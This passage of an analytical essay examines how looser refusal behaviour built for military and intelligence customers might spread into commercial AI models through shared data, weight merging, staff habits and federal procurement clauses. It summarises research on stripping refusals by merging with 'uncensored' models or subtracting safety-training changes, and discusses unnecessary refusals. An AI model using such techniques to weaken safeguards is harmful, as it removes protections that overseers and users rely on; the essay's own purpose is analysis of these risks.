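The memo is also an instruction to agencies, so it doesn't bind companies by itself. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the government would need to change its acquisition regulations before such directives could bind contractors. Until then, a company's obligations depend on its contract. An exempt agency may still insist on a strict clause, and intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to want one.

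### What the Pentagon contracts let companies receive

Biddle reports that all four of the Pentagon's contracts with the companies also contain an "information sharing" provision. It allows the companies to receive sensitive material that could include "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", along with briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The companies in turn brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and give feedback on its AI strategy.

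The behavior that a benchmark dataset encourages depends on how the Pentagon scores it. If the Pentagon counts any refusal as a failure, a developer can raise its score by making the model refuse less. An engineer might make this change only in the government variant. But if the same team also ran the test on the commercial model and treated a low score as a defect, it could make that model more permissive too, even if no Pentagon questions entered the model's training data.

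The Pentagon also had a broader aim for this exchange, which the contracts describe as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. "Frontier AI models" usually means a company's most advanced general models, so the phrase could mean that military experience should improve the models everyone uses. It could also mean that the companies would keep refining the prototypes they were building for the Pentagon, which would fit the rest of the contracts better.

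Neither provision shows that a company has trained a commercial model on military material. Approval to receive a dataset is not permission to use it for every purpose, and the heavily redacted contracts may contain limits that the public can't see. But the provisions do show that at least some information about the military's needs reaches the people who build the models.

### Data the developer wrote itself

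The barriers are strongest for agency staff's prompts and the answers they receive in a classified system, and much weaker for unclassified material that the developer creates after learning what the agency wants.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company built Claude Gov on direct feedback from government customers, so it learned about their needs even though it can't read their conversations. An official could tell the company that the model too often refuses to summarize reports about explosives, without sharing any of the reports. The company could then invent examples, write a grading guide and train a reward model. The questions Army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner AI's test of refusals show that people can write realistic military requests from general experience, without quoting classified documents.

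M-25-22 probably wouldn't cover most of this material, because its prohibition applies to the data an agency puts into a system and the results that come out, not to conversations an engineer made up. Ordinary classification rules wouldn't stop the reuse either if the examples contained nothing classified, although a developer that wrote them inside a secure facility might need the government's permission to take them out. The contract could give the government rights over the examples, or the company could have an internal rule against mixing government and commercial data. No such contract terms or internal rules are public for any of the four developers.

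The same goes for answers that a government variant writes on the developer's own computers. The company has to test the variant before delivering it, and those tests can produce thousands of answers to unclassified prompts. If the variant is particularly good at cybersecurity or a rare language, the company might want to train a commercial model on its answers. Those answers would also be the most likely to pass on a relaxed restriction subliminally, especially if the commercial model came from the same base model.

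A company could remove every classified document and every mention of an agency from training data that includes a government variant's answers and still pass on some of the variant's behavior. To keep that behavior out reliably, the company would have to exclude all of the variant's answers, regardless of their content.

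## Spread through merged training runs

Merging training runs could carry a relaxed restriction from a company's government variant into its commercial model, even if the commercial model's training data excluded everything the government variant wrote, scored or selected. There is no public record of a developer doing this. But several large developers train specialized versions of a model and merge them into a general one, and a version trained for intelligence analysts could be merged in the same way.

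### Why developers train specialists

A company can use software to check a model's math answers or run its code, and reward the model automatically for getting these right, but judging a refusal usually takes people. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, describes one way to combine different kinds of training. Cohere trained a model to follow instructions, then trained six copies of it, one each for code, safety, math, multiple languages, long documents, and answering from retrieved documents. It merged the six into one model, trained six more specialists from the result, and merged those too. Cohere then trained the merged model further in a final "polishing" phase.

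Merging models let separate teams at Cohere work in parallel with their own data and settings. The company could also rebalance the merged model without retraining it, for example by giving more influence to the model specialized in code. Testing took the most resources, because Cohere tracked 500 measures.

The same advantages would apply to a government run. Staff with clearances could train it on their own schedule, and the company could decide afterward how much of it to use. The company might well want to use some, since commercial customers would also pay for skills like Claude Gov's in languages and cybersecurity. Classification is the main obstacle, so a run that used only unclassified material is a more realistic candidate for merging.

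### Combining the weights

The simplest kind of model merging is arithmetic on the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) set out the version that most later work builds on:

M = B + s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Here B is the weights that all the runs started from, M is the weights of the merged model, and n is the number of runs. The change c₁ is the first run's finished weights minus B. The share s₁ is a number that sets how much of that change goes into M. Each of the other runs has its own change and share. The calculation applies to each weight separately, so all the runs need the same architecture.

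If the shares add up to 1, the merged model is a weighted average of the finished models. Cohere used this method and chose the shares by trial and error, after finding that more complicated methods brought no significant improvement. But the shares don't have to add up to 1, and they can be negative. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting the change made by safety training can recover an unsafe version of a model.

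A toy example shows how the shares might affect refusals. Suppose merging acts directly on a model's log-odds of refusing a certain request, the natural logarithm of its chance of refusing divided by its chance of answering. The starting model's log-odds are 0, a 50% chance of refusal. The commercial run moves them to +2, an 88% chance, and the government run moves them to −1, a 27% chance.

| Merge | Calculation | Log-odds | Chance of refusal |
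|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial run alone | 1 × 2 | +2 | 88% |
| 90% commercial, 10% government | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) | +1.7 | 85% |
| Both changes added in full | 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) | +1 | 73% |
| Equal average | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) | +0.5 | 62% |

Giving the government run a 10% share of the merge lowers the chance of refusal by about three percentage points, which a release test could easily miss. Averaging the runs equally lowers it by 26 points, which would be hard to overlook.

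Changes to real networks may not combine so simply, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly. A change to an early layer alters what every later layer receives, so two changes can interact. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives some support to the simple picture, arguing that adding two changes to a model produces internal features close to the sum of those produced by each change alone. Cohere's results were more mixed. Raising a specialist's share usually improved the merged model in that specialist's field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict.

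The shares can also be misleading if one run changed the weights much more than another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, one trained to classify how harmful a request was and the other to refuse requests designed to trick it. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the trick requests, but classified harm with at most 12.9% accuracy. According to the researchers, the refusal training overwhelmed the other run because it had made larger changes throughout the network.

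In that experiment, the merged model leaned toward refusing. A government run that moved the weights far toward compliance might similarly dominate the merged model's behavior, even with a modest share of the merge.

### Distilling specialists into a general model

A company can also use the specialists to produce training data for the final model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes this approach in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It trained specialists in six fields, including math, programming and searching for information, all from the same base model, and each produced data in its own field. Models trained on this data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

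That last stage combined reasoning, multi-step tasks and training on human preferences in a single run. DeepSeek's reason was that models trained in successive stages tend to forget earlier lessons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company kept the specialists for its next generation but replaced the combined stage with on-policy distillation from those specialists.

Distillation gives a company more control over what it takes from a government run than averaging weights does, because averaging takes a share of everything the run learned, including what to refuse. With distillation, the company could use the run only to teach translation from Pashto, say, and have other specialists teach everything else. But subliminal learning makes this control incomplete, especially if the teacher and student share a base model, as DeepSeek's specialists and final model do.

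A third possibility is to train one model on government and commercial work together, instead of training specialists, and use the system prompt to indicate which rules apply. Cohere already sells something similar to businesses. Command A allows sexual content in its "contextual" mode and avoids sensitive topics altogether in its "strict" mode, but both modes use the same weights. A government mode could work the same way, but the looser behavior could spread to the other modes, as mentions of goblins did from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

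OpenAI's coding models are the clearest recent case of a specialized line joining a company's main product. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that its new general model "incorporates the industry-leading coding capabilities of GPT‑5.3‑Codex". The Decoder notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* that there was no general-purpose GPT-5.3 Thinking model, only the Codex variant. OpenAI therefore released these capabilities in a specialized model one version before adding them to its general one.

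"Incorporates" could mean that OpenAI merged weights, distilled the coding model, or trained GPT-5.4 on the same data. The announcement is also about a skill, which a company can pass on without also passing on looser refusals. The closer comparison would be GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. There is no public record of OpenAI incorporating that model into its main line of models.

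### What merging does to refusals

Merging can weaken a model's safety training. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They took three open models with seven or eight billion weights and merged each with an "uncensored" version of itself, from which the internal direction that controls refusal had been removed. They varied the uncensored version's share from 0.2 to 1, then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers agreed that it was.

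| Share of the uncensored change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 26.8% | 18.2% | 50.7% |
| 0.4 | 32.5% | 24.7% | 57.8% |
| 0.6 | 46.0% | 30.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 58.0% | 38.0% | 62.7% |
| 1 (uncensored model) | 60.3% | 53.0% | 65.2% |

The figures are the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. Treating each rate as if it were the chance of a harmful answer to a single request allows a rough check of the toy example. A straight line in log-odds between the original and the uncensored model predicts that a share of 0.6 would give 42% for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 59% for Mistral. The measured rates were 46%, 31% and 59%. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess for this kind of merge, though its prediction was too low for Qwen and too high for Llama.

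In an equal average of five runs, each run would have a share of 0.2. At that share, the damage was about one percentage point for Llama and seven for Qwen. A company that tested refusals carefully would probably notice the larger change and might well miss the smaller one. It wouldn't learn much from testing skills, because Qwen scored 80% on a set of school math problems both before the merge and with a share of 0.6. The merging method made little difference. Ma and colleagues tried four, and the results were within 3.5 points of one another.

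The researchers also merged the same models with a version trained only on math. Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose from 48% to about 65%, roughly the same increase as with the uncensored version. The apparent safety gains in Qwen and Llama came mostly from how the test scored copyright requests. So merging a government run into a commercial model with weak safety training might make the model less safe, even if nobody had relaxed that run's refusals. The largest commercial models may be less affected than Mistral-7B, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

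*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested a different kind of merge, combining each of two finished chat models with the base model it came from. As the base model's share grew, the merged models' safety scores on a toxic language test fell to around the base model's level. Their scores on a hazardous knowledge test stayed nearly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen. Merging apparently made the models more likely to produce toxic text without increasing their knowledge of weapons.

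The paper argues that such merges add no new risk to the public, because anyone can already download the base model. That argument is reasonable for open models, but it doesn't apply to a commercial model whose weights are secret, since the public has no access to the looser version until the company merges it in.

### Whether a company can repair the damage

Other steps usually follow merging. A company can do another round of safety training, test the result before release, and drop a run that causes problems.

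To find out whether any specialist model makes the others worse, Cohere merges the specialists repeatedly, leaving out a different one each time, which takes little compute. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training examples were sometimes enough to cause these "collisions". To reduce them, Cohere gave every specialist a little training data from the other fields.

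If a company merges the weights from separate training runs, it can test whether the relaxation made for government customers has spread to its commercial model. It can build a version without that relaxation by setting the government run's share to zero and adjusting the other shares, then give both models the same requests. If the company used distillation instead, it would have to repeat the training to make the same comparison.

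*Command A* reports that the polishing phase, which came after merging, had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. Cohere generated four answers to each prompt and trained the model on the best one, then alternated between different kinds of preference training, partly to fix problems that merging had introduced. This suggests that the last round of training can matter more than the merge before it. But Cohere was merging in a safety specialist, not trying to undo a deliberate relaxation, so its results don't show how much of a relaxation would survive. DeepSeek closed the gap with its specialists in skills, which is little evidence about refusals.

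Hammoud and colleagues had some success repairing safety problems during the merge itself. They generated examples of safe behavior and examples from the specialist models' fields, then used both to choose how to combine the models. The resulting models did well on both safety and expertise. To use this method, a company would need to know beforehand that safety was at risk and have examples covering the affected topics.

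Ma and colleagues provide the best measurements of how complete a repair can be. They tried to remove the damage from the weights without retraining. They compared a model with an uncensored copy to estimate which direction in the weights controlled refusal. Before merging another training run, they deleted the part of that run's weight change that lay along this direction. They tested the method on Qwen with several runs, each merged at a share of 0.6. The original model gave harmful answers to about 20% of the test requests.

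| Run merged into Qwen | Harmful answers after an ordinary merge | After a repaired merge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored with the recipe used to find the direction | 46% | 18% |
| Uncensored with a different recipe | 62% | 42% |
| Uncensored by fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Ordinary instruction-following examples | 28% | 29% |

The repair worked fully when the researchers knew how the refusals had been removed, and hardly at all when fine-tuning had weakened them. Claude Gov and GPT-5.4-Cyber are both fine-tuned, so runs like these would probably resemble the third row more than the first. A developer could still retrain the merged model on refusals, which this experiment didn't test.

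The same measurement also failed to warn of harmful behavior. Only about 0.1% of the fine-tuned run's change lay along the refusal direction, no more than for a run trained on math, yet the fine-tuned model on its own gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing a run directly is more sensitive than examining its weights. A company considering a government run should therefore test the run's behavior before merging it.

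Release tests may also miss some of the damage. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes borderline answers from merged models that toxicity classifiers didn't rate as bad enough to refuse, even though other measures showed the models drifting away from the safety-trained version. A model can also refuse plainly worded requests but still be easy to trick. After Ma and colleagues merged a math run into a larger Google model, Gemma-2-9B, it gave harmful answers to only 2% of plain requests but to 60% of a smaller set of requests disguised with well-known tricks.

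The original Gemma had the same weakness, so the merge didn't cause it. But a company that tested its merged model only with plain requests couldn't tell whether the restored refusals were as firm as the ones the model had lost. Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4o that retraining can hide problems in the same way.

Leaving the government run out of the merge avoids all these difficulties but loses whatever the run did well. That loss may be smaller than it looks. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen on math, code, medicine, finance and law, almost none of the resulting change lay along the refusal direction. A company that wants its government variant's skill in a rare language could probably train a commercial specialist in that language on unclassified text, with the ordinary refusals intact, and merge that specialist instead.

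## Company rules, habits and purchasing terms

Government work could lead a company's commercial models to refuse less even if the company keeps every government dataset, checkpoint and training run separate from them. Its staff decide what those models should refuse when they write the behavior standard, instruct the reviewers who grade answers, set the classifiers and draft the terms of use. If government work changes what these people consider acceptable, they will train the next commercial model to their new standard.

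Some of these people probably meet with the military. Biddle reports that the Pentagon's contracts provide for engineers and policy experts from all four developers to hold "tabletop exercises" (game-like simulations of real situations) with the department. Google was also to lead seminars for the military on "responsible AI", so developers can influence the military too.

Suppose a developer's policy team spends a year deciding which questions about explosives a defense customer may ask. At first, every decision needs a lawyer and a long meeting. By the end of the year, the team has a list of 40 kinds of request it considers safe to answer, and nothing has gone wrong. A product manager then asks for help with complaints from mining engineers. The team sends the list, and the company trains its next commercial model to answer those requests.

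This example is hypothetical, and there is no public record of it happening at any developer. It would also be hard to prove, because the mining engineers had a reasonable complaint and the company might have written much the same list for them even without a defense customer, in which case this wouldn't be migration.

### How organizations get used to risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when people in an organization repeatedly accept something that violates their own standard, until they no longer see it as a violation.

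The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. In the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. Vaughan traced a sequence that then recurred over the following years:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as erosion on a ring.
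2. They officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations to estimate how much damage a ring could survive.
4. They concluded that the damage was within a safe margin and officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

Each successful flight then seemed to confirm the decision before it. When the damage got worse, engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted, and the original design mattered less and less. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. But they couldn't prove that cold made the damage worse, and they had accepted similar damage before. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it.

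Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find violations. Staff had come to see pressure from schedules and budgets as a normal part of the job. Information about the rings was also scattered across so many offices and documents that hardly anyone saw the whole pattern, a condition she called structural secrecy.

### How well the comparison fits

A developer that grants an exception to a government customer might go through similar steps. Staff notice that the customer wants something outside the rules, discuss the risk, approve the request with conditions, and deliver the model. If they hear of no harm, the next request looks like a small extension of the last one. Competitors that have already said yes add to the pressure to approve it.

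The developer may also get less feedback than the shuttle engineers did. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after most flights, so engineers could measure the damage. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may never learn how the military used it. Biddle reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If a company can't see problems, a year without known ones is weak evidence that a relaxation is safe, but its staff could easily come to treat that year as a good record.

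The comparison fits less well in other ways. An O-ring fails at some physical limit whether or not engineers know where it is, but a ban on military use is a judgment about what a company should allow, and the company may reasonably decide that the ban was too broad. For example, a blanket ban could rule out helping an army hospital with paperwork, and lifting it for that purpose wouldn't be a lapse in safety.

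When a company rewrites a published policy, staff know that the rule has changed, and critics can compare the two versions. The engineers Vaughan studied also wrote down their decisions, so keeping records doesn't by itself keep standards from slipping. It helps when somebody outside the group compares the latest decision with the original standard, which is much easier with a public policy than with an internal one.

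Normalization of deviance would be more likely in material that developers rarely publish, such as reviewers' grading guides, classifier thresholds and informal views about borderline answers. Published policies record what companies decided deliberately, but they don't show whether unwritten habits also changed.

### What the companies changed, and for whom

| Date | Company | Change | Who it applied to |
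|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses | All users |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allowed exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies | Government customers |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledge not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance | Google's own projects, for any customer |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | Agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, but kept two | The U.S. military |
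| February 2026 | OpenAI | Accepted "all lawful purposes" on classified networks | The Pentagon |
| Undated | OpenAI | Adopted principles for national security and law enforcement work | Government partners |

Only OpenAI's 2024 change rewrote the usage rules for everyone. It removed the broad ban on military use, but a ban on weapons work seems to have survived in some form. The Washington Times (2025) describes the change as erasing both bans, but OpenAI told the newspaper in January 2024 that its policy still didn't allow anyone to use its tools to develop weapons, harm people or destroy property.

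OpenAI also told the newspaper that some national security uses "align with our mission". The company therefore changed a rule for all its users at least partly with government work in mind, giving a defense contractor or a military historian the same permission as an agency. This is the closest documented case of changes made for government customers spreading to commercial users through company rules.

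OpenAI gave this permission in its terms of use, though, and there is no sign that its models became more willing to answer military questions. About two years later, GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the military questions in EdgeRunner AI's test, so a company can drop its military ban and still sell a model that refuses nearly every question of this kind. Nobody had tested OpenAI's models on those questions before the policy changed, so the result can't show whether refusals fell afterward.

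Google's change is harder to classify. According to Biddle, its old pledge covered surveillance and technology whose main purpose is to injure people. The pledge limited what Google would do with its AI for private customers as well as governments. Removing it let Google accept more kinds of work but didn't change what an ordinary person could ask Gemini.

Anthropic's changes applied only to government customers and left its public usage policy in place. But they gave the company two standards, and staff who work with both might come to see the looser one as the sensible default, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

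### OpenAI's "case law"

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* describes most clearly how one decision about government work could shape later ones. The company plans to apply its principles through a set process and document the results. It expects these decisions to build up "case law", like the earlier rulings that courts consult in a common law system.

The principles exclude mass domestic surveillance, attempts to evade the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, made without appropriate human judgment and accountability. They don't rule out offensive military operations or work on targeting, though OpenAI says that systems that automate substantial parts of targeting need heightened scrutiny. A person doesn't have to approve every action a system takes, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the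 duration and other limits.

In 2024, OpenAI emphasized that its policy didn't allow anyone to use its tools to harm people. The principles show how far its position on government work has moved since, though the two documents have different purposes. OpenAI calls the change "an evolution in our approach" and attributes it to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats.

Written precedents could prevent the kind of slide Vaughan described, because reviewers have to give reasons that later reviewers can check. But they could also cause one if each approval is used to justify the next. For example, if OpenAI approves a system that identifies vehicles for a human analyst, the next team can argue that a system that also ranks the vehicles is only slightly different. After several such decisions, OpenAI might approve something it would have rejected at the start.

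OpenAI plans to share its precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow. Unlike courts, which publish most of their rulings, it makes no commitment to publish them. Sharing precedents internally makes sense if the aim is consistency, but the people who set rules for commercial models may then learn what colleagues have approved for a government.

The principles list "model behavior specifications" among the safeguards for these partnerships. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it writes a separate specification for each government deployment or uses its public Model Spec for everyone. Separate specifications would keep government exceptions out of the public document. If OpenAI used one document, any government exception written into it could affect every model OpenAI trained from it.

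### Refusals by companies and their employees

In 2026, Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks that left out its two remaining bans, and it sued when the government barred it from federal work. This is the main evidence against the idea that companies steadily become more compliant with government customers, because a company that had got used to saying yes would probably have given in earlier.

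Anthropic refused to drop some of its restrictions for the military, but it had already agreed to drop most of the others. Its refusal shows that some limits can survive strong pressure, especially when a company has stated them publicly and its leaders are committed to them. Less prominent rules, such as how much detail a model may give about explosives, lack that protection. The refusal also didn't stop Google, OpenAI and xAI from quickly reaching agreements for classified work after the dispute.

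Employees can slow an AI company's decision to accept a government deal, partly because losing skilled researchers would hurt the company. Albergotti reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept the deal to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. He also notes that competitors could recruit Google employees who object to how quickly the company accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Employees don't all agree, however. Some at OpenAI argued that the company should supply the military so that xAI's Grok wouldn't gain an advantage. Similar reasoning can lead a company to loosen the standards for its commercial products because a competitor's are looser.

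### Conditions on the product an agency buys

Government customers can also set conditions on how a model behaves. When an agency buys the ordinary commercial product, the developer may find it simplest to meet those conditions by changing the product for everyone.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral, nonpartisan tools, and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

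Neither principle forbids a model to refuse requests. A model that writes a poem praising one party's senator but refuses to write one praising the other's would probably fail the neutrality test, but its developer could fix this by having it write both poems or neither. The order could therefore make a commercial model more or less permissive, depending on how the developer complies.

Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to instruct agencies on how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to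 report answers that violate the principles. An agency may also ask about system prompts and the kinds of output that safety filters restrict. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

These requirements do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. They therefore bind civilian agencies more than the customers for whom companies have relaxed their models. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If she is right, a vendor might comply mostly by submitting documents, without changing its model much. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

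### GSA's attempt to forbid refusals

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, released the first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of a company's "discretionary policies".

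This resembled what the Pentagon had been demanding from Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The timing suggests a military demand was spreading into civilian purchasing, though it doesn't prove that one led to the other.

The draft didn't require contractors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore have met the rule by switching off filters and changing the system prompt for its government customers, which wouldn't have affected the public product. The draft's effect on refusals trained into the weights is less clear. These refusals often reflect the company's own policies, which the system was not supposed to apply, but the company wouldn't have had to retrain the model to remove them.

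The draft would also have barred contractors from training models on government data or using it to inform their strategy and other business decisions. Models customized for the government would have been for its exclusive use, and contractors would have needed written permission to benefit from them elsewhere. These terms would have prohibited several kinds of migration, including some that work through people's judgment. For example, a product manager who read an agency's prompts and loosened the commercial rules because of them would arguably have broken the contract.

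But exclusive use could have had the opposite effect on some decisions. A company that built a custom version for an agency would have lost the right to use that work for anyone else, while it could have offered an independently developed improvement to all its customers. That might have encouraged developers to avoid custom work altogether and make the ordinary product acceptable to agencies.

Industry objected to the draft, and GSA published a new version on June 17. The new version dropped both the "any lawful" license and the rule against refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Under it, the government could use a model only for the purposes in the contract, and only with its commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

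The June draft was stricter about neutrality, however. It required contractors to ensure compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, whereas in March GSA had asked them to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. Pullin and colleagues note that GSA also listed ways bias could enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The June draft thus asked for the commercial product and also set conditions on how developers trained it, which could have changed the model for every customer.

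BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to exempt most companies that provide language models as a service. It argued that the clause should cover these companies only if they build and run custom systems for the government, because the others probably couldn't comply.

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls the new neutrality standard substantially more relaxed. The clause drops the explicit ban on partisan or ideological bias and requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may still run automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to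 GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

FedScoop's account mentions no ban on refusals, but under the final text contractors must try, within reason, to build and train a model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information". Read literally, this means training the model to answer factual questions, which could discourage refusals. GSA more likely meant that the model should be accurate when it does answer, as in the earlier versions, but a contracting officer who objects to a refusal could try to invoke the literal reading.

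The clause took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says GSA plans to add it on November 6 to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies buy common products. GSA must still complete formal rulemaking with public comment, so the wording could change again. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four developers are separate from GSA's, so the clause presumably doesn't govern them.

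Contractors still can't train models on government data unless the contract expressly authorizes it, and the government owns custom work made specifically for it. But according to Mondaq, a new exception lets contractors keep their rights to "general capability gains" that don't incorporate, derive from or reveal government data. It could be hard to tell whether this exception covers an engineer's general sense that a model is too cautious about chemistry. That impression arguably derives from government data if the engineer got it from reading an agency's prompts, but it may not if it came from an official's casual remark.

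FedScoop also reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The notice goes to the government and not the public, so agencies could learn that a model has become more permissive before anyone outside the company has tested it.

### Whether one version is cheaper

A separate government version costs money because the developer has to train it, test it and update it whenever the commercial model changes. If an agency's condition doesn't bother other customers, one version that satisfies everyone is cheaper.

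Indirect sales strengthen this argument. Vought points out that agencies often get models through resellers or as part of other companies' software. A reseller can add a system prompt or a filter, but only the developer can change the training. The developer may have no contract with the agency and little reason to build a special model for it. A condition on training will therefore probably either change the general product or have no effect.

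Behavior tuned for government customers might not spread into commercial models, because developers already maintain several versions, such as Claude Gov, Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber. Changing a prompt for one customer takes less work than maintaining a separate version, and Vought includes customizable system instructions among the controls that agencies may ask vendors about.

Whether a government purchasing condition changes commercial models probably depends on what it requires. Most customers would also like more accurate answers, and a company would have trouble marketing its government model as more truthful than its public one. An agency that wants help with offensive hacking relies on legal authority that ordinary customers don't have, so the company has good reasons to keep that version separate. Conditions about balance, tone or needless refusals are therefore the most likely to reach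 the public, and those about weapons and cyberattacks are the least likely.

### Other reasons for refusals to fall

Developers had reasons to reduce refusals before they had large defense contracts. In March 2024, three months before it announced its exceptions for government agencies, Anthropic said that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and that the new Claude 3 models were significantly less likely to refuse borderline requests. Complaints from ordinary users are enough to explain a change like this, because a nurse checking a dosage or a novelist writing a murder scene has little reason to keep paying for a model that refuses to help.

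Competition makes complaints about refusals more urgent. A customer whose request is refused can easily try another company's model, so each developer has a reason to refuse no more often than its rivals. If one company loosens its model's restrictions for a government customer and its public product becomes more permissive as a result, the others may follow for purely commercial reasons. Their models would then have changed partly because of a rival's government contract, which would not appear in their own records.

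Better judgment of context can also lower refusal rates without making a model more dangerous. A weak model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because it reacts to the word "kill", while a better one understands the request. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 on its consumer site fit this explanation. The model refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did, and its record on harmful ones was almost the same. But without the site's system prompt, the new model gave some help with harmful requests more often than the old one, so better judgment may not explain the whole change.

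Political pressure can affect government and public products at the same time. A developer might make its public model more willing to discuss divisive subjects because it fears criticism from the administration, even if it sells nothing to government agencies. The government would then have influenced the model without being a customer, and the change would not have come from a government variant. If the company changed its model to keep a federal contract, purchasing would be the cause. Company announcements rarely give enough detail to distinguish the two cases, and comparisons of refusal rates can't reveal a company's motives.

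OpenAI's published rules are another possible cause. In its Model Spec, the company tells its models to assume good intentions and avoid needless refusals, so models trained to follow it should refuse less. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, more than a year before its Pentagon contract. But it had already dropped its ban on military use with national security work in mind, so government customers could still have had some influence.

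## Testing commercial models from outside

Researchers outside a company can test whether its commercial model has become more permissive by sending it the same requests every few weeks and counting the refusals. They can't tell from the counts whether government work caused a drop, because refusals also fall for commercial and technical reasons, and outsiders can't see why the company changed its rules.

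Nobody appears to have published a test designed to detect whether behavior tuned for government customers spreads into commercial models. The closest studies tracked refusals on social and political subjects or checked whether a service was still running the same model.

### Tracking refusals over time

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a public system that monitors refusals, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 issues, from gun policy to censorship in China. About every two weeks, the system sends each page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to DeepSeek's chatbot, with an instruction to repeat the text. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

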